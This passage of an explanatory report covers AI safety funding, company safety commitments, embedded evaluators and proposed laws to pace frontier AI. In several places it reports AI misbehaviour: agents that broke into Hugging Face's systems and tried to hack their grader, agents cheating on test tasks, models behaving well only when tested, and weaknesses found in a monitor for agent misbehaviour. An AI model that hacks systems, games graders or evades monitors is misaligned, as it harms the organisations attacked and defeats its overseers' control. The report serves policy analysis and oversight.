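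Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI only modestly, because developers would soon have found another way to make their models follow instructions. He thought early practice with a simple form of alignment justified the speedup. His argument can't be tested directly, but developers' enthusiasm for the method since then supports his claim that they wanted something like it. If the method brought useful protections forward by two years and dangerous models by only a few months, its benefits outweighed its harms.

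Companies will probably do safety work that has large commercial benefits even without a grant, so funding it adds little safety and little hazard. Research with no obvious commercial use is more likely to need a grant and less likely to speed up AI. By this reasoning, the Alignment Project's money is better spent on theory than on improving chatbots, and its offer to connect researchers with venture capital to commercialize alignment research deserves some caution.

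But under this rule, a grant can pay for the invention of a safety method that has no effect on any model in use. Companies adopted training from human feedback quickly because it improved their products. They may ignore a method that makes a model slower or less helpful, even if it is much safer, unless customers or a law demand it.

### Donors with ties to AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. According to Pirate Wires, this was about three-quarters of what Elon Musk had given. Open Philanthropy made the grant more to influence how OpenAI handled safety than to fund any particular research, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. That researcher, Dario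 Amodei, and his sister Daniela later helped found Anthropic.

Two years after the grant, OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise far more money than donors could offer, and it became one of the leading developers of frontier AI. The grant may have improved some of OpenAI's decisions, but a board seat gave Open Philanthropy much less influence over the company than investors and competitors had. Critics argue that Open Philanthropy, a safety donor, helped start the race it was worried about. OpenAI would probably have found the $30 million elsewhere, which weakens this criticism but also makes it doubtful that the grant achieved much.

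The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 showed a different danger, that a major funder can fail suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund that February to protect humanity's long-term future, and AI safety was one of its main interests. It had promised well over $100 million by the time FTX went bankrupt in November. Its staff resigned, some grantees never received their money, and others worried that FTX's creditors would demand back what they had already spent. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity with similar donors, told Pollard that people in this movement have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

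Resolution starts with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though it hopes to add others. The donors who might replace Coefficient Giving mostly owe their money to the AI industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited by Pollard.

That transfer removes a personal conflict of interest, but the funding still depends on how well the industry does. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. For example, Redwood Research was one of two organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Redwood's largest known grant comes from a foundation whose main donors had invested in a rival of OpenAI. There is no sign that this connection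 affected Redwood's findings, but a company unhappy with an investigation could easily bring up this connection.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80% within two years. One commenter relayed an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude that the chance of this is 10%, and suspected that the estimate was too low. A donor with three-quarters of her wealth in these companies would lose 60% of her total wealth. Another commenter replied that the loss might not matter much, because AI would then be advancing more slowly and safety research would be less urgent. This is a fair point if the crash comes because the technology has stalled, but not if the technology keeps advancing and investors have found that competition leaves no profit in it.

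Public money partly solves this problem, since tax revenue does not rise and fall with one company's shares. But publicly funded bodies can still depend on AI companies. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies show it their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that it relies on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's planned AI biosecurity lab compute, model access and support worth up to £200 million, twice what the government is putting in.

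### Measuring progress

AI safety researchers have no measure of progress comparable to dollars per watt for solar power or chlorine in the air for the recovery of the ozone layer. They can count papers or staff, but these measure effort. Even the conditions on Resolution's extra $52 million concern its hiring and its need for compute. Resolution aims partly to find out why alignment might be hard, so discovering that its whole approach cannot work would also be a kind of success.

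Behavioural tests partly measure progress. When the AI Security Institute finds a flaw that a developer has missed, the developer can repair it. But a rise in the number of flaws found could mean that models are getting worse, that testers are getting better, or both. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

Researchers have two better replies. The first is to create a problem with a known answer, as Anthropic did with its hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, and the one that failed had less access to the model and its training data than the others. Researchers can compare methods fairly this way, but a fault they plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. The second is to work on questions whose answers can be proved right or wrong. Resolution chose theoretical research partly for this reason, and ARIA's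 programme relies on software that checks proofs. But a proof is only as reliable as the description of the world it uses, and "safe" is much harder to define for a general-purpose assistant than for an electricity grid.

Safety funders mostly use push funding, mainly because nobody could yet write the terms of a prize for an aligned model. Funders can offer prizes for smaller things, such as finding a planted fault or proving a stated theorem. For the rest, they have to back several approaches and accept that some will fail. Delaney and colleagues recommend choosing approaches unlike those the companies are already pursuing.

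### Who should set the priorities

If nobody can measure which research works best, funders' judgement matters more. Some critics object to leaving that judgement to rich donors. The political theorist Rob Reich has argued that large foundations exercise public power without answering to voters or customers, and that tax deductions make other citizens pay for part of the donations. In 2022 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote that billionaires connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had steered AI safety towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers who label data.

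Reich also gives the best defence of foundations when he argues that they can run long, risky experiments that elected governments would avoid. Philanthropy's role in the mirror life warning fits that description, and so does Redwood's early work on control. In both cases private donors paid to explore a question, and governments or companies could use or ignore the results. The defence is weaker when donors provide most of a field's money for many years, because young researchers then learn to propose what those donors like.

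Gebru's complaint is partly about facts. The survey Trout cites suggests that machine learning experts want more safety research whether or not the question mentions bias, so concern about safety is not limited to a few donors. But these experts are not the public either, and their answers are little help in deciding how to divide a budget between catastrophes and present harms. A legislature has a better claim than a foundation to make that political choice.

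Mixed funds such as the Alignment Project are one compromise. A government institute leads the project, outside experts advise it, and companies and philanthropists contribute money. No single donor could close it by leaving, although losing OpenAI's share would shrink it by about a fifth. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is at the other extreme because the company owns it outright. Anthropic has promised to explain in the coming months how it will govern the fund. At its November value, the fund could pay for the Alignment Project's first round about 2,000 times over.

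## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

The companies that build frontier AI decide whether to use outside safety research, how much of their own compute goes to safety and when to release a model. American law leaves most of these choices to them. Corporate responsibility in AI therefore consists largely of promises to do more than the law requires, such as reserving compute for alignment or holding back a dangerous model until safeguards are ready. A company that lied about its safety work could face a case for deceiving consumers, but companies can usually replace a published policy with a weaker one without breaking any law.

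### Who could enforce a promise

Journalists and critics can damage the reputation of a company that breaks a commitment, if they find out. Employees are better informed, and their threats to resign can influence a developer because it can't easily replace its best researchers. But many employees own shares that gain value when the company grows quickly. Investors can replace managers, though they seldom do so for growing a company too fast. Business customers care about faults that expose their own data and much less about harm to strangers. Fear of regulation can restrain a whole industry at once, as it did with DuPont and its rivals, but it fades when politicians lose interest.

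These pressures combined at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but the directors had a legal duty to the non-profit's mission, and staff and investors overruled them.

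### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Four months earlier, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to find a way to align AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be spent over four years. The pledge was therefore based on what OpenAI had in July 2023 and would not grow with later purchases. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had 100,000 chips at that point and doubled its stock every year, the pledge would cover 20,000 chips. After four years, that would be 1.25% of OpenAI's 1.6 million chips.

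The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

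OpenAI's pledge had a four-year term and no schedule, so the company could provide most of the compute late. But it is hard to defend the shortfall on those grounds after OpenAI closed the team that was supposed to use the compute. The pledge could have been unusually easy to check, since an auditor can count chips and hours far more easily than judge whether a model is safe. However, OpenAI had published no timetable or accounts, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked.

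### Safeguards tied to capability

A company safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a model might acquire, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will have in place if a model passes a threshold. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By February 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and helped develop the idea, listed frameworks from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

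These frameworks have affected products. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. It therefore added filters to block requests for such help and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Taken literally, that could require Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone in every case where it lacks adequate safeguards. The new version separates the company's own commitments from its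 recommendations for the whole industry, and puts commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour in an appendix. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others raced ahead would not help anyone. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

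In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. Anthropic (2026) says the new version is meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research organisation, cautiously supports the change, arguing that an honest policy is better than a commitment the company would not follow. GovAI also worries that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

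Outside review has already had some effect. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February Risk Report on AI automating AI research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the text. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

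That disagreement matters because in most frameworks the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. A developer that wants to release a model has a motive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. It can also edit the framework. By 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Frequent revision is sensible in such a fast-changing field, but it makes it harder to hold the company to particular wording.

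### Claude Mythos and first use for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. According to California Insider, the company said Mythos could exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software first.

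This is differential development within a single product. Because the same model can serve an attacker or a defender, Anthropic could speed up one use only by choosing who got the model first, not by building a different technology.

The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast people can repair software. After reviewing the public evidence in June 2026, the research group Epoch AI judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model quickly finds 3,000 serious flaws, programmers repair 300 a month, and attackers get an equally capable model after seven months. By then, 900 flaws will still be open. Doubling the repair rate would fix them all in time, but finding the same flaws faster would make almost no difference. Users also have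 to install the repairs to be protected.

Anthropic's own restriction lasted less than seven months. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. After that, defenders in the programme kept an advantage only to the extent that the safeguards worked.

Anyone could check that Mythos was not on public sale, but outsiders know much less about how Anthropic chose the participants or what they did with the model. Large technology companies were well placed to take part, while a hospital or town council running old software had to wait for its suppliers. Because a dramatic warning about a product's power is also good advertising for it, independent assessments like Epoch's are more useful than the company's own description.

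### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

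The two-page accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that governments might one day turn the measures into law.

The companies were under public pressure when they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Political donations reported in the same article give reason to doubt that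 the Trump administration would punish a company that broke its commitments. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting the companies. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It must also announce by then how it will introduce controls on its models. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date.

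Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge whether the audit is meaningful. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also set their own minimum standards, whereas financial auditors work to accounting rules that their clients did not write. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task and write itself an easy standard, and still meet every deadline.

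The accord does have one advantage over OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's first framework: six competitors accepted the same duties at once. A company that pays for an internal team and an auditor knows that five of its rivals have promised to do the same. The founding members of the DNA suppliers' consortium had the same assurance about screening.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development. Much of the risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models internally, which outsiders can't learn from testing the model alone. A model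 may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

In a September 2026 essay on pacing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting permanent outside evaluators. Days later, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. It also said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can insist on removing information in narrow categories agreed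 beforehand, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It showed how much narrow categories can cover. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of what it was based on. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry about spillover, since a published account of how to speed up AI research could help everyone do it. But a company would also want to keep such information from its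 competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published a month before the terms, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Gyges doubts that METR deserves so much trust, arguing that it has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed the social ties, and also that some AI company staff have desks at the research centre where it works. An accountant with comparable ties might have to refuse the job. But METR has criticised two Anthropic reports, which is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

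OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire each have a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look for this during training, in tests and when OpenAI's staff use the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

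In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge.

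Even short reviews by outside researchers can find faults that AI companies have missed. In October 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR researcher had found similar weaknesses at Anthropic in March. The companies could then repair these weaknesses, whether or not the public ever read the details.

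### Scorecards, resignations and employees' fears

The accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the Biden White House in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have scored low because they kept their security measures secret. But the public has little reason to rely on commitments that outsiders cannot verify.

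The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded AI companies twice in 2025. None got better than a C+ overall, and none got above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute's choice of criteria reflects its views, though outside experts did the grading.

Scores for models' behaviour are a useful addition to scores for companies' policies. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Two of Google's models cheated in 8.0% and 62.8%. All these developers are covered by the same accord, so signing it is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

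Resignations are another kind of evidence. Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and in 2026 staff at both leading companies made the same complaint. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. People who resign are not a representative sample of staff, but Leike and Robinson had been in charge of work that OpenAI cited as proof that it was being careful.

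On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more capable than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

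Both companies in the report were holding back models they could have sold, which may be a sign that the promises are working. However, as Anthropic's reply indicates, a company that uses an unreleased model to write code and do research is already exposed to much of the danger. Customers, journalists and most outside testers cannot see this. The only outsiders who can check are evaluators working inside the companies, and their access depends on the companies' consent.

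### Restraint and the race

The main argument against restraint by one company is that it hands the lead to others. If a company leads its nearest rival by L months and delays a model by D months, the first model of that kind arrives later by only

min(L, D)

months. With a lead of two months and a delay of six, the world gains two months and the careful company ends up four months behind. It then has less revenue to spend on safety and less influence over rules and customs in the industry, and the new leader may be less careful. This reasoning explains why Anthropic's newer policy makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. It also suits the company's commercial interests, and every developer can use it at the same time.

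The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader. In practice, rivals study a released model to learn what is possible and imitate it, so withholding it may slow them somewhat. Even a short delay can help a great deal if people use it well, as Glasswing's participants tried to do. If rivals show the same restraint, the world gets the full six months of delay.

Other AI companies have copied some of Anthropic's safety commitments. They adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI agreed to host evaluators after Anthropic had promised to. In both cases, companies also copied a promise in a weaker form or followed when the leader loosened it.

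Voluntary measures can also make later legislation easier. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could write that rule quickly because companies had already shown that such frameworks were practical. However, each company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons. The fines also give companies' lawyers a reason to word future commitments more vaguely.

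Mythos had a faster effect on the federal government. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Trump administration, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for officials to examine certain models before release, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the order to the Mythos announcement. Officials were probably alarmed more by the model's hacking ability than by Anthropic's decision to withhold it. But if Anthropic had put the model on sale, they might have learned of that ability later and under worse conditions.

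Anthropic suffered for being first when, later in June, the administration applied export controls to its Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. A rival could conclude that developers who describe a danger openly will be the first to face restrictions, and decide to disclose less about its own models.

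## Proposals to slow frontier AI by law

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, but a law could bind its rivals too. During 2026, researchers and then the heads of some AI companies began asking governments to limit how fast companies make frontier AI more capable. They call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying when anyone develops AI of a given capability. No government appears to have passed a law that does this.

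### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Since August 2025 these companies have had to test their models, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market.

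California's SB 53, already in force, requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

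Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes both state laws, and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says Anthropic supported them because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and he cites Collingridge's dilemma as a reason for waiting. He thought the risks were clear enough by mid-2026 for binding rules.

None of these laws limits the speed of development. A company that published a framework, tested its models and reported its accidents could double its spending on capability research every year and still comply. The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market, so the developer could still use it internally to build the next one.

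### How pacing entered the debate

In June Amodei still wanted AI regulated roughly as the United States regulates aircraft. An approved tester would check powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. The proposal could delay a release but would not limit the research behind it.

In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The request was modest because it sought the means to slow down without asking anyone to start, but it came from employees of the companies that a slowdown would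 hurt.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

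Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian states. He noted that some useful coordination between companies is "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

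According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), xAI founder Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Neither statement committed a company to anything.

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed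 the main training run of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Lotz reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Counting compute, then capping it

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI development, has worked out how a pacing law might operate. In August Lifland and colleagues offered the US government four options:

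- a temporary pause, with companies using all their compute to serve customers;
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months;
- a limit on the risk each company creates, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, judged by outside assessors.

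They consider the risk limit ideal but the hardest to apply, because assessing the risk is so subjective. In November their colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) set out a simpler plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, based on something auditors can count.

A company would first log every job on its chips, recording how long it ran, who started it, and which model and data it used. Since chips differ in power, the company would convert their hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI tools and human reviewers would then classify each job. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Training from human feedback does both, so it would fall under the cap.

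The company would publish the resulting shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe about 30 projects drawn at random from those the company had not classified as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of the compute in that category were going to capability research, 30 independent draws would miss all of it about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The auditor would still have to recognise a disguised project from its description.

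Once this accounting worked, companies or a regulator could cap the share of compute used for capability research. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, a company starts with 66% of its compute on capability research, including customer data that it later trains on, and cuts this to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%. Misuse detection and research that does little for capabilities, such as safety research, each rise from 4% to 11%.

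Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use that term for a period in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The estimate holds only if the cap starts on time, covers the leading companies and cannot be easily evaded. It also depends on how much research slows when it has less compute, and on the group's forecasts of when automation will arrive. Those forecasts are early, with members' median dates for an AI that matches the best human AI researchers all falling in 2027. Larsen and Dean call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over and would use the time to arrange something more lasting.

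The same group has estimated the effect of Amodei's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The figures for Amodei's measures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | About 1 year to the intelligence explosion |
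| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months to AI that matches the best AI researchers; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Postponing one main training run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Postponing a training run achieves little because the company's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, which the eventual run then uses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this unused progress a "software overhang". It could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumes, and a foreign government could steal it before then. A law that only delayed large training runs would therefore slow AI less than it appeared to.

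### California's SB 27

In early December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would write both of these ideas into law. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), the bill would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion in the past year on frontier AI research, including staff pay.

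From 1 April 2027 such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Under a deployment lag, the developer also could not use a model to automate frontier research for some time after last changing it. During that time the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. From July 2027 a state agency could limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

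The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank, so its effect will depend mostly on the numbers legislators choose. A 60% cap would hardly affect a company like the one in the AI Futures Project's illustration, while a 10% cap would be stricter than the project's own proposal. The timetable is also ambitious, because California laws normally take effect the following January, and one that starts sooner generally has to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

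Lifland and colleagues think the main loophole is that neither limit covers models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less training, so a new model just under that threshold may outperform an older, larger one. A company could then do its research with small new models and avoid much of the lag, and perhaps much of the cap. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's latest model, without any lag, and sell the results back to that developer.

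The bill would not require independent verification of companies' compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. Each developer could choose how to measure its compute, and would naturally choose the method that made its research share look smallest. Only the state's attorney general could sue. The maximum fine for each day of a violation would be the greater of $1 million and a percentage of worldwide revenue, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. A fine of $1 million a day would be a small expense for a company that had just raised $81 billion and wanted to get ahead.

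Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill despite these flaws, and think it might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. Because they have advised one of its sponsors, the weaknesses they list are better evidence than their support.

Congress could also pass a law that overrides state rules. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any federal statute should replace the growing patchwork of state laws. If such a statute had only transparency rules, it could prevent California's attempt at pacing.

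### Dividing a company's compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what such rules would cost and achieve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a company's compute into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

Capability then improves at the speed

φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the company's total compute and φ(F) reflects how much a model of capability F helps with research. The exponent ε measures how strongly research responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so halving the compute for capability research cuts its speed to √0.5, or about 71%, of what it was.

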